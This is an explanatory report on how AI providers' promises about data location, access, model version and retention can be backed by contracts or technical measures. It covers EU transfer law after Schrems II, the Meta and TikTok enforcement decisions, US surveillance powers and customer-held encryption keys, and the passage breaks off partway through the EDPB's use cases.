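# Technical and contractual assurance of where AI systems and data run

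## What providers promise about where AI runs, and what can back the promise

Deployment commitments are an AI provider's promises about where its service runs, who has access to it, which software and model it uses, and what limits apply to keeping and using the customer's data. Most organisations that use large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it) send their text to a provider instead of running a model on their own computers. The provider runs the trained model on the text and returns an answer, a step called inference. The computers often belong to another company, the operator, such as Microsoft or Amazon.

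A customer cannot tell from an AI system's answer whether it was computed in Frankfurt or Virginia, or whether the provider kept a copy of the question. The customer therefore has to rely either on a legal duty backed by audits and penalties, or on a technical mechanism that stops the provider from breaking its promise or lets an outsider detect a breach. How far such mechanisms can replace legal duties has become a practical question especially in the European Union, where courts and regulators have had to decide which measures still protect personal data when a foreign state can order the provider to hand it over.

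### Four promises

A single label such as "data residency" can cover several promises, and they fail separately.

Providers' location promises concern where they store data and where they compute on it, which may be different places. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, a help page for business customers, treats the two as separate settings, both available in Europe. Even with both switched on, OpenAI guarantees the region only for work done on GPUs, the chips that do the model's heavy arithmetic. Other processors may still route a request or extract text from an uploaded PDF or Word file elsewhere in the world, which is a large exception for customers whose files contain confidential information.

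Microsoft offers three options for the models in Foundry, its catalogue of hosted AI models: processing within the geography the customer picked, processing anywhere in the EU for a customer based there, or processing wherever the model is available. Stored data stays in the chosen geography under all three. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a narrower choice. In October 2026, customers using the company's own developer interface could pick only between inference in the United States and inference anywhere, with storage in the United States. The large clouds also sell Anthropic's models, but InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Foundry had no European data zone for them, and quoted a forum comment from a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow their use there. One comment is weak evidence about banks in general, but it does show a location promise deciding a purchase.

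The access promise concerns who can read the data, wherever it is stored. Microsoft lists datacentre technicians and software engineers among the teams that run its cloud. For its hosted models, it also employs human reviewers to look at prompts that an automatic system has flagged as possible abuse. A manager must approve each reviewer's request for access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EEA, meaning the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers work in the EEA too. Without such a rule, a support engineer in Seattle could open a file stored in Frankfurt, even if the provider had kept its promise about location.

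A provider may also commit to what runs, meaning the model, its version and its settings. A bank that has tested one model would object if the provider swapped in a cheaper one without saying so. Substitution can also happen in good faith. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) deals with gateways, services such as OpenRouter that sit between an application and many model providers, choose a provider for each request and fall back on another when one fails. A change of route can change which company reads the prompt, and perhaps in which country, so a loose promise about what runs can undermine a strict one about location or access. Providers can make the commitment quite exact. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy naming the approved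 versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text.

Finally, a provider can limit how long it keeps data and what it uses the data for. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI commits not to keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request, and not to let its staff review them. It also commits not to train models on business customers' data unless they opt in. A footnote adds that the law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it retains images flagged as such despite this commitment.

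Data retention also creates a conflict between a customer's wish for secrecy and a provider's duty to watch for misuse. Some dangerous uses can be detected only by comparing many requests, which a provider cannot do if it keeps none of them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was testing a system that would look for patterns automatically and send the company only a narrow warning signal, while Anthropic required customers to let it keep logs. Anthropic has since said it will soften that rule, and such terms can change within months.

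### Contractual and technical assurance

Assurance is confidence based on either a legal duty (contractual assurance) or a mechanism (technical assurance). The two kinds take effect at different times.

A contract deters breaches because the provider stands to lose money, customers and perhaps a licence, and the customer may have a right to send auditors. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Recommended cyber security contract clauses for cloud services*, written for public and private buyers, covers data residency and privileged access, such as that held by administrators. However, a clause cannot physically stop an administrator from accessing a disk. After a breach, the customer can claim damages or leave, and a regulator can impose a fine, but these remedies depend on somebody discovering the breach. A provider that knows a breach would leave no trace has less reason to fear the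 penalties.

Unlike a contract, a technical mechanism acts mainly before and during a breach. Beforehand, it can deny the provider the means to break the promise, as when the customer encrypts a file and keeps the key. During an attempted breach, it either blocks the attempt or records it in a form the provider cannot secretly alter. Afterwards, it may supply evidence, but it does not compensate anyone. It also covers only the acts its designers anticipated. Encryption can keep an operator from reading a letter, but once the operator can legitimately read it, encryption cannot control whether the operator uses it for billing or market research. With every mechanism, the customer still has to trust some component or company.

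Some checks that look technical are closer to promises. A Microsoft customer approved to switch off storage for abuse monitoring can check that it is off by looking for a "ContentLogging" entry with the value "false" in the account's settings. Anthropic includes a field in each reply that gives the region where inference ran. Both checks help customers catch their own configuration mistakes. But the provider's software writes these values, so a provider that lied or was wrong about its own systems would still show the expected value.

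Providers do a good deal of real engineering that goes beyond a settings page but that outsiders can't test, so customers have to rely on the provider's description. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it designed its managed Kubernetes service, which runs customers' packaged software, so that its staff have no technical pathway to customer content. If that is right, the design prevents breaches, but customers know about the design only from AWS. Apple sets itself a harder standard for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI requests too large for its phones. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists "verifiable transparency" as a requirement, meaning that outside researchers should be able to check the company's privacy commitments for themselves.

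### Protection from whom

The value of either kind of assurance depends on whom the customer is worried about. Five parties come up again and again.

- Other customers. Operators put many customers on shared machines, and a flaw in the software that separates them could expose one to another. The operator wants to prevent this as much as the customer does.
- A rogue employee. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how operators run language models, warns that an administrator with full system privileges can inspect a machine's memory and take out prompts or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The employer is again on the customer's side, and the approval rules at Microsoft address this person.
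- The operator as a company. Here the decision to look at the data, or to keep it, comes from management. Internal approval rules are no help, because the party that wrote them can rewrite them. A contract has more grip, since a company has assets and a reputation to lose.
- A state that orders the operator to hand data over. The operator may be entirely honest and still comply, since a contract between two companies does not release either of them from the law. This is compelled access.
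- The chip maker. Hardware protections against all the others generally rest on secret keys inside the processor and on the maker having built it as described.

Analyses of hardware-based protection differ in which attackers and attacks they consider. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) counts cloud providers, cluster administrators and other tenants as possible attackers on a language model. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the trade body for hardware-based protection, sets limits in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). It excludes attacks during chip manufacture or while the maker installs the keys, as well as long and invasive physical attacks on the chip. Its stated goal is to make access by the platform's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that nation states may weigh that cost differently. A mechanism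 can therefore work very well against a curious administrator and still leave open what happens when a government seeks access.

Model providers that run their models on another company's machines fear that the operator will copy the weights, since anyone who has the weights can run the model. The same hardware protections can serve both the provider and the customer, which is one reason commercial interest in them has grown.

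### Why the provider can normally read the prompt

Engineers distinguish between data at rest in storage, data in transit across a network, and data in use during computation. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) explains data in use to company boards as "when I send a question to a chatbot". Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. Microsoft, for instance, encrypts everything its model services store.

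In an ordinary AI service, the user's device encrypts the prompt and sends it over the internet to the provider. A server there holds the key for that connection and decrypts the prompt so that the model can process it. Software then splits the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The GPU multiplies those numbers by the model's weights, layer after layer, to choose the next token of the answer. It repeats this for every token, while the prompt or numbers computed from it stay in memory. The server then encrypts the answer and sends it back. The prompt is in the clear, meaning readable, from decryption until the machine clears its memory, and so is the answer once it is generated.

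If the prompt stayed encrypted, the model's calculations would produce nonsense, because good encryption makes data look random. Messaging services can use end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient hold the key, because their servers only pass messages on, whereas a model has to work on the content. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company's own service cannot use end-to-end encryption because the data-centre hardware needs unencrypted access to the request.

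Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and obtain an encrypted result. Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times ordinary computation, report that a simple image-recognition task takes minutes, and judge it impractical for language models. The alternative in commercial use is the trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and encrypts it. It can also produce a signed report on the software it has loaded, which a remote party can check (remote attestation).

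### Four terms from European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, assigns duties by role. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, stress the importance of these roles, which determine who is responsible for compliance. The roles depend on what each party actually does, so a company cannot escape a controller's duties by calling itself a processor in the contract.

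A third country is any country outside the EEA. A transfer is, roughly, the sending of personal data to a third country, but the GDPR never defines the term. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions that must all hold for a transfer: a controller or processor is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question, it sends the data or otherwise makes them available to a different controller or processor, and that recipient is in a third country.

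"Makes available" includes remote viewing, so a transfer takes place when a processor in a third country looks at data stored in the EU, even on a screen while fixing a fault. An employee of a Polish company who opens its database from a laptop abroad does not make a transfer, because the employee is part of the same controller. But companies in one corporate group can count as separate parties, so an Irish subsidiary that sends staff records to its parent in a third country does make a transfer.

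The exporter needs a legal basis for any transfer. This may be an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the destination country protects personal data well enough, or a safeguard such as standard contractual clauses, which are terms the Commission has approved in advance. Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, exporters relying on such clauses have had to assess whether the clauses are enough on their own.

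An AI service can be subject to foreign law even if no data leave Europe. The EDPB gives the example of a Danish company that hires an EU processor whose parent company is in a third country. The processor keeps all the data in the EU, and nobody outside, including the parent, has access. Hiring this processor is not a transfer. But the parent country's law also applies to the processor, so that country's authorities may order it to hand over the data. If it complies, that disclosure is a transfer, and if complying violates the Danish company's instructions, the processor becomes an independent controller for that disclosure. The Danish company must consider this risk before signing, because the GDPR allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

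### A hospital and its patient letters

Suppose a German hospital wants a language model to summarise patient letters, the reports doctors write to one another about a patient's illness and treatment. It signs a contract with the European subsidiary of a US company, which runs the model in a data centre in Frankfurt. The hospital is the data controller and the subsidiary is its processor. Similar products are already on sale. OpenAI extended in-region GPU inference in Europe to eligible ChatGPT for Healthcare customers, according to a January 2026 update to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). The hospital's provider makes four promises.

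- Location: the provider will store and process the letters and their summaries only in Frankfurt.
- Access: nobody outside the hospital, including the provider's own staff and its US parent, will be able to read them.
- What runs: the model version that the hospital tested, with the settings it approved, will write every summary.
- Retention and purpose: the provider will delete each letter and summary as soon as it has returned the answer, and will use neither for anything else.

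## What contracts achieve against foreign access orders

A foreign government can force the provider to break its promise about access more easily than its other three promises to the German hospital. The European subsidiary may sign a contract promising in good faith that nobody outside the hospital will read the patient letters, but if a US agency later orders the parent company to produce them, the parent cannot refuse by citing the contract.

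European courts and regulators have dealt with this situation for more than a decade. Their best-known rulings concern social networks, chiefly Facebook and TikTok, but the same reasoning applies to any provider that can read what its customers send, as AI service providers normally can.

### Whom the clauses bind

The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), known as *Schrems II*. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, had complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook's Irish company sent European users' data to its parent in the United States. An earlier complaint by Schrems had led the Court to annul one EU-US data transfer arrangement, Safe Harbour, in 2015, and Facebook now relied on standard contractual clauses. The Irish authority thought these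 could not make up for the weakness of US law because, as the Court recounted, they give people contractual rights against the exporter and the importer but do not bind the US authorities. It took the matter to the Irish High Court in 2016, which referred it to the Court of Justice in 2018.

The Court's reasoning went as follows.

1. Personal data must keep a level of protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own when it goes to a third country, whichever legal tool the exporter uses.
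2. Standard clauses bind the exporter and the importer. They cannot bind a foreign state, which never signed them.
3. The clauses are still valid. In some countries the recipient can keep its word on the strength of the clauses alone. In others it cannot, particularly where the law lets public authorities interfere with the rights of the people concerned.
4. The exporter therefore has to examine the law and practice of the destination before it sends anything.
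5. Where that law falls short, the exporter may add measures that make up the difference.
6. Where no measure does, the exporter must suspend or end the transfer, and if it fails to, the data protection authority must step in.

In the same judgment, the Court examined US law because Facebook's transfers also raised the question of whether Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision that had replaced Safe Harbour, was valid. It found that section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) set no limits on the power it conferred, that the supervising court approved whole programmes rather than individual measures, and that Europeans had no effective remedy. The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), announced that Privacy Shield was invalid but the clauses remained valid.

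The Court upheld the clauses even though it found that they could not protect people from US surveillance. It was judging a standard form for use with every country, and no such form can bind every government. The Court considered it enough that the clauses oblige the parties to check whether they can comply, and to stop the transfer if they cannot. The exporter must separately assess whether a particular transfer is lawful. Lawyers call this a transfer impact assessment, and Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 16 July 2020, C-311/18, Schrems II*, a practitioner's summary, traces the duty to this ruling.

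It is a lot to ask a hospital's legal department to judge a foreign power's surveillance law, some of which is secret. noyb, the campaign group of which Schrems is honorary chair, complained to the EDPB that large processors push responsibility onto small and medium customers that cannot possibly oversee them. It wanted regulators to act against the importers directly.

The Court did not describe the added measures. According to noyb, the judges at the hearing were mostly interested in the interception of data in transit through cables and other countries. noyb found little legal basis for the added measures beyond a non-binding recital in the GDPR and two passing remarks in the judgment, but it supported "zero access" approaches. If neither the importer nor the authority can reach the data, an order produces nothing. noyb understood that US surveillance law can compel a company to hand over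 only what is in its "possession, custody or control", and warned that some states may treat deliberately blocking access as an offence in itself. The EDPB later worked through seven use cases, accepting some and rejecting others, in recommendations finalised in June 2021.

### Three American powers

Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence draw up a certification, with rules for choosing targets and searching the collected data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the certification, but no judge approves individual targets. Under PRISM, or "downstream" collection, the government sends a provider an identifier such as an email address, and the provider must hand over the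 matching data. "Upstream" collection takes communications from the internet's main cables, with the help of the companies that run them.

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, covers intelligence gathering outside the United States, including from undersea cables. It places no duty on companies. An agency that taps a cable does not send anyone an order, so a contract clause about how the provider will handle orders has no effect on the tapping.

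The CLOUD Act of 2018 is part of criminal law. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to produce emails from its servers in Ireland under a US warrant. The Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. To obtain the content of messages, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, which is far more specific than a section 702 certification. The Act is also the power that bears most directly on a promise to store data in Europe, because its legal test is control. Whether a US parent controls the data of its Frankfurt subsidiary depends on facts such as who holds the administrators' passwords and whose instructions the subsidiary's staff follow.

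Section 702 formally lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, after the House of Representatives failed to extend it the day before. However, EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), from a US privacy group that wants the law reformed, notes that the surveillance court had already recertified collection until March 2027, and that this certification outlasts the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* dates the court's approval to March 2026, citing lawmakers and their aides. Companies therefore still have to hand over data, according to WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*. US agencies have used the provision to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year.

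In November 2026, supporters of section 702 in Congress were trying to revive it. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the arrival of a new Democratic majority that would probably want changes. Two days later Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pressing for a vote in the outgoing Congress. An exporter who assesses US law at the end of 2026 therefore still has to take section 702 into account. If Congress does nothing, the companies' duties under it should end with the certification in March 2027, but the exporter would still have to consider the executive order and the CLOUD Act.

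### Meta: clauses with every extra but one

After *Schrems II*, Meta Ireland (formerly Facebook Ireland) kept sending data to the United States. It switched to new standard contractual clauses, which the European Commission had written with the judgment in mind, and added measures of its own. The Data Protection Commission (2023), the Irish regulator, announced on 22 May 2023 that this was not enough. It fined Meta Ireland €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend transfers within five months and to stop unlawfully storing or otherwise processing the data already in the United States within six months.

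The Data Protection Commission (2023) reviewed Meta's measures group by group. Meta had policies for refusing disproportionate requests, a team to review government demands, and a rule that the American company would notify the Irish one of any order unless the law forbade it. It encrypted data in transit, controlled staff access and kept logs. It also promised to challenge orders it believed unlawful, seek waivers of secrecy requirements, and lobby for better laws. Few exporters could assemble as many measures, and a hospital negotiating with a large provider would probably get far fewer.

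The regulator accepted that some of these policies were genuine attempts to reduce the problem, but held that the measures must bring protection up to the EU's level. None did, because Meta must disclose the data if it receives a valid request under section 702. The new clauses did not change this. The regulator considered their improvements largely procedural, such as the written assessment of foreign law.

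The regulator was particularly critical of the duty to challenge orders. Meta said that it reviewed whether each request was lawful and produced data only in response to valid legal process. But the Court of Justice had found the US legal power itself too broad, so an order could pass Meta's review under American law and still breach European law.

The regulator left open whether encryption in transit protects data against cable tapping under upstream collection or Executive Order 12333. It found that such encryption gave no protection against PRISM, in which the government requests data from the company that holds it in readable form. Meta's servers decrypt the data they receive, as an AI provider's servers decrypt prompts. None of Meta's measures kept Meta itself from reading the data, and a social network that ranks posts and sells advertising could hardly have adopted one that did.

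Meta also argued that requests were limited in number and scope, so the real risk to users was small. The regulator replied that it could not reconcile this with the Court's findings, and that a risk-based approach has no place where the essence of a fundamental right is at stake and interference does occur. It conceded, however, that the EDPB's recommendations do not exclude a risk-based approach. A hospital could make the argument more forcefully than Meta did, because intelligence agencies do send requests to Facebook but are unlikely to seek a summary of somebody's hip operation, though the hospital would have to document the argument.

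Meta also could not rely on the GDPR's exceptions for particular situations, such as transfers that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. The regulator held that these exceptions cannot justify systematic, repeated bulk transfers. Meta had not yet sought consent, but the regulator's preliminary view was that a single agreement could not cover every future transfer, and that people would first have to be told that US law does not protect them as EU law does. A hospital that sought consent through a line on its admission form would face the same difficulty.

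Regulators agreed on the law but disagreed about the penalty. The Irish authority had proposed only the suspension. Four of the 47 supervisory authorities objected that Meta should also pay a fine, and the EDPB decided in their favour in April 2023. Meta appealed and asked the Irish High Court to put the decision on hold, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In July 2023, before the five months were up, the European Commission adopted a new adequacy decision for the United States, and companies that joined the scheme no longer needed the clauses.

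### TikTok: who has to prove it

Meta lost because it was clear what US law required of it, whereas TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, lost because it had not shown what Chinese law meant for its users. The Data Protection Commission (2025) announced the TikTok decision and fines of €530 million on 2 May 2025. TikTok kept European users' data on servers in Singapore and the United States, and staff in China accessed it remotely. According to the law firm note *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (Simmons & Simmons, 2025), this was the first enforcement action on transfers to China and the first to concern remote access instead of storage.

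The regulator based its finding on TikTok's failure to meet its burden of proof, and did not need to establish that any Chinese authority had obtained data. An exporter that relies on clauses has to verify, guarantee and demonstrate that the data keeps an equivalent level of protection. TikTok maintained that Chinese law did not apply to data that staff only viewed from China. Yet its own assessment, which it gave to the regulator, described how parts of Chinese law differ from EU standards, including the laws on counter-terrorism, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence. Because TikTok had not assessed the law properly, it could not choose suitable additional measures or show that the ones it had were working.

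The Irish data protection regulator fined TikTok €485 million for transferring European users' data to China and €45 million for a privacy policy that, until December 2022, neither named China nor mentioned remote access from there. TikTok had six months to comply or suspend the transfers. The regulator took account of Project Clover, TikTok's unfinished programme of changes to its handling of European data, but still ordered the suspension. The Irish Times' *TikTok fined €530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (2025) reported that TikTok would appeal and had warned of far-reaching implications for other companies.

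Throughout the inquiry, which began in September 2021, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it wrote to say that it had discovered in February that some data had been stored there, and that it had since deleted it. The regulator learned of the mistake from the company, more than three years into a formal investigation that gave TikTok every reason to answer correctly. Nothing in the regulator's account suggests that TikTok lied. A large operator may not know where every copy of its data is, and in that case even an honest promise about location is only as reliable as the operator's internal records. The Irish authority opened a second inquiry, into the storage itself, in July 2025.

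### Why a European data centre does not settle access

The hospital might keep everything in Frankfurt so that the rules on transfers, with their assessments and added measures, would not apply. The German data protection authorities considered this arrangement in a joint decision of 3 February 2023. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, they took the same view as the EDPB did of the Danish company's processor, that the mere possibility of a foreign order is not a transfer but the controller must weigh it when choosing a processor.

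The German decision adds a test for that choice. A processor that foreign law can force to act against the controller's instructions may not qualify, unless it has technical and organisational measures that ensure it will comply with the GDPR. The authorities expect the controller to examine this case by case and to document it. Their checklist includes the following points:

- how parent and subsidiary propose to resolve conflicts between the two legal systems, and whether they can realistically keep to that;
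- whether the processor has broken data protection law before;
- how likely and how severe the penalties are under each system;
- whether its technical and organisational measures can actually prevent an unlawful disclosure.

A company caught between two laws may break the one with the smaller penalty, and a contract with a customer such as a hospital adds little to the penalty on either side. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, which addresses this conflict, a foreign order does not by itself make a disclosure lawful, and EU courts and authorities may recognise the order only on the basis of an international agreement such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. An American company's EU subsidiary can use Article 48 as a legal argument with the American authorities, but the article does not give the parent company immunity in an American court.

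On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate committee of inquiry into public procurement. He said he could not guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data from Microsoft without the French authorities' agreement, but added that this had never happened. He said Microsoft examines each request, resists those without a proper basis and asks the requesting authorities to approach the customer instead.

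A Microsoft lawyer, testifying under oath, would not give the guarantee that marketing phrases such as "your data stays in Europe" lead customers to assume. This was not an admission that Microsoft passes European data to Washington, though it is sometimes taken as one. Any US provider that can read its customers' data faces the same limit, and if it signs an absolute guarantee, it is promising something outside its control. Operators have responded with "sovereign" clouds, which put European companies or staff in charge. The alternative is to make the data unreadable to the provider. France's highest administrative court gave weight to such an arrangement in its 2021 ruling on Doctolib, a medical booking service that used an Amazon subsidiary.

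### What contractual duties still do

The standard contractual clauses that the European Commission approved in 2021 still contain duties that a hospital would want in any contract with a foreign provider, even if the law did not require them. The importer must tell the exporter about an order for its data or, if the law forbids this, try to have the ban lifted. It must review whether the order is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and hand over no more than the order requires. It must also submit to audits. The people whose data is at stake can enforce most of these terms and claim compensation, although they did not sign the contract.

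A duty to challenge helps against an order that goes beyond the requesting state's own law. A police force may ask for a whole mailbox when its warrant covers a week, or ask the cloud operator for records that it could get from the hospital. Authorities are more likely to make such requests if companies comply without reading them. The Meta decision shows that the duty does not help against an order that is valid under the foreign law.

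Notification also works only partly. Intelligence orders usually come with a duty of secrecy, so the hospital will probably never hear of one. But the importer must also warn the hospital if it has reason to believe that it can no longer comply with the clauses, for instance because the law has changed. The hospital can then suspend the service, the step the Court of Justice cared about most, without knowing of any particular order.

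Audits and liability protect customers better against other parties than against foreign governments. An auditor can find that a provider keeps prompts longer than it said or lets too many engineers open them, and the threat of damages gives management a reason to fix such problems. Neither does much against a lawful secret order, because the provider may be unable to show the auditor that it exists. Still, legal duties are what oblige a company like TikTok to answer a regulator. The Court has also accepted that the clauses can be sufficient without technical measures when the destination country's law meets the European standard in practice.

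### The framework now in force

Under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the adequacy decision of 10 July 2023, an exporter currently needs neither contractual clauses nor additional measures to send data to a participating American company. Participants, more than 3,700 in November 2026, publicly commit to the framework's principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces those commitments. A separate part of the arrangement covers surveillance. Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, limits surveillance by American intelligence agencies to what is necessary and proportionate, and Europeans can bring complaints to a Data Protection Review Court inside the US Department of Justice.

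Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Data Privacy Framework, and lost on 3 September 2025. In *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (2025), Allioui, a legal scholar at Strasbourg, criticises the ruling as less demanding than the *Schrems* judgments. The court assessed US law as it stood when the Commission adopted the framework, so it did not consider later events such as President Trump's removal of several members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The removals left the board, which helps appoint the review court's judges, unable to function.

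Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds, all concerning government access. They challenge the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, the court's creation by presidential order rather than statute, the bulk collection of data without prior independent approval, and the president's power to secretly update the list of purposes for such collection. The appeal was still pending in late November 2026.

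A separate challenge to the framework arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU law requires independent supervision of data protection, and the Commission's decision mentions the FTC 259 times, by noyb's count in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. noyb called on the Commission to withdraw the framework and argued that the review court's independence is even less secure, since it rests on an executive order that the president can change at any time. In July the EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework.

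The Commission has not done what noyb wants. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, as saying on 19 November that the matter was under "ongoing assessment". She said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access, and did not affect other transfer tools such as standard clauses. Other institutions supervise those tools. Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not yet filed it.

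Klingvall's distinction is sound as far as it goes, and it affects how much exporters would need technical measures if the framework fell. If the Court of Justice or the Commission ended the framework only because the FTC is no longer independent, exporters could go back to the clauses. These might well suffice, because the limits in Executive Order 14086 protect European data under any transfer tool, as the EDPB confirmed in 2023. If the Court instead accepted one of Latombe's grounds, it would be finding US surveillance law inadequate again. The clauses would then be insufficient for the same reason they were in Meta's case, and an exporter whose provider can read the data would have to find a measure that prevents this or stop sending the data. noyb's argument about the review court points to this more serious outcome, so the Commission's reassurance about other tools holds for *Slaughter*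 itself but not necessarily for what may follow from it.

While the framework stands, the hospital may lawfully let a participating American company handle patient letters, and it can more easily justify using a provider with an American parent in the assessment that the German authorities require. Adequacy means that US law restrains US agencies well enough and gives patients somewhere to complain, but the agencies may still be able to obtain the letters. The provider had promised that nobody outside the hospital would be able to read them. Transfer law does not require this, and an adequacy decision cannot ensure it.

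## Encryption with keys the provider does not hold

Cloud providers encrypt almost everything they store, but by default they can also decrypt it. Encryption therefore prevents compelled access only if someone else controls the keys.

### Who can use the master key

Cloud storage usually relies on two layers of keys. When the hospital stores a patient letter with its provider, the following happens.

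1. A key management system, a separate service that creates and guards keys, generates a random data key for the letter.
2. The storage server encrypts the letter with the data key.
3. The key management system encrypts the data key with a master key, which stays inside the system. Engineers call this wrapping.
4. The server stores the encrypted letter next to the wrapped data key and erases the plain copy of the data key.

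To open the letter, the server sends the wrapped data key back to the key management system, which checks that the requester has permission, unwraps the key and returns it. The server then decrypts the letter. The two layers let a customer replace the master key by rewrapping many short data keys instead of re-encrypting whole archives. But anyone who can get the system to unwrap the letter's data key can read the letter without seeing the master key. Compelled access therefore depends on who can use the master key, and providers sell several arrangements under similar names.

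By default, the provider creates, stores and uses the master key. Encryption then protects files if someone steals a disk, but not if the provider receives a legal order to disclose them, because the provider routinely decrypts files as part of its normal operations.

Many providers also let the customer supply or control the master key inside the provider's own system ("bring your own key"). The key typically sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. The hospital can set the access rules, read a log of each use, and delete the key, which makes the letters permanently unreadable. These controls help protect against a rogue employee, but the device is in the provider's data centre and the provider's software decides which requests reach it. The EDPB (2021) warns that American companies' duties under section 702 may extend to the keys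 that make the data readable. The hospital cannot test from outside whether the provider could make the device respond.

Finally, the customer can keep the master key outside the provider's system, on its own premises or with a European company. There are two versions of this. In client-side encryption, the hospital encrypts each letter on its own computers before uploading it, and the provider never receives a usable key. The provider can store and return the letters but cannot search or display them. In the other version, the provider's server sends the wrapped data key to the outside key holder, which unwraps it and sends it back so that the provider can work on the letter. The key holder can keep its own log and cut the provider off at any time. But while the provider works on a letter, it has the plain data key and the plain text. The key holder also cannot tell from a request whether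 the letter is for a doctor or an investigator.

### Five arrangements the EDPB accepts

In all seven use cases in the final version of the EDPB's Recommendations 01/2020, the exporter has already concluded that the foreign law is problematic and applies to its transfer in practice. The EDPB found an effective technical measure in five of them, provided that the exporter meets every condition.

Use case 1 is encrypted storage, for instance a backup held by a third-country hosting company that never needs to read it. The exporter must encrypt the data before sending it and verify who the recipient is. The algorithm must withstand the codebreaking resources of the recipient country's authorities. The software must implement it correctly, be well maintained and have no known vulnerabilities, and someone must have verified this, for example through certification. The exporter must manage the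 keys reliably. Only the exporter, or an entity it trusts in the EEA or in a jurisdiction with essentially equivalent protection, may control them.

The encryption must also stay secure for as long as the data needs to be confidential. The EDPB points out that authorities may copy encrypted data now and keep it until they can decrypt it. A patient letter may mention a hereditary disease, so it could need to stay confidential for decades.

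Bring-your-own-key does not meet the custody condition if the provider's system holds the key, however the customer generated it. Client-side encryption does.

Use case 2 covers pseudonymised data sent abroad for analysis, typically for research. The exporter replaces names and other identifiers and keeps sole control of the information that would reverse the replacement. It must also show by thorough analysis that the foreign authorities could not identify anyone even by combining the data with what they probably already have. This is hard to show for free text. For example, a letter about a 54-year-old organist with a rare blood disorder, admitted on a given date, could identify the patient without a name. The EDPB adds that authorities are likely to have records of people's use of online services, and they can match such details against those records.

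Use case 3 covers encryption in transit as a safeguard against an agency that taps cables. The parties must use up-to-date protocols that resist eavesdropping and tampering, agree on a trustworthy certification authority (a body that vouches for each side's public keys), and test their systems for vulnerabilities and back doors. If there is reason to doubt the transport encryption, they must also encrypt the content end to end. These measures address upstream collection and surveillance under Executive Order 12333, but not orders to the recipient.

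Use case 4 covers a recipient whom the foreign law protects from government access, such as a lawyer or a doctor treating the patient jointly with the exporter. The protection must cover the recipient's keys and passwords as well as the data. The exporter has to encrypt the data end to end, and only the recipient, the exporter or a trusted entity in a safe jurisdiction may hold the decryption key. The recipient must not use a processor in a way that lets the authorities get the data from it. A protected American specialist who pasted the German hospital's letter into an ordinary cloud chatbot would break that last condition.

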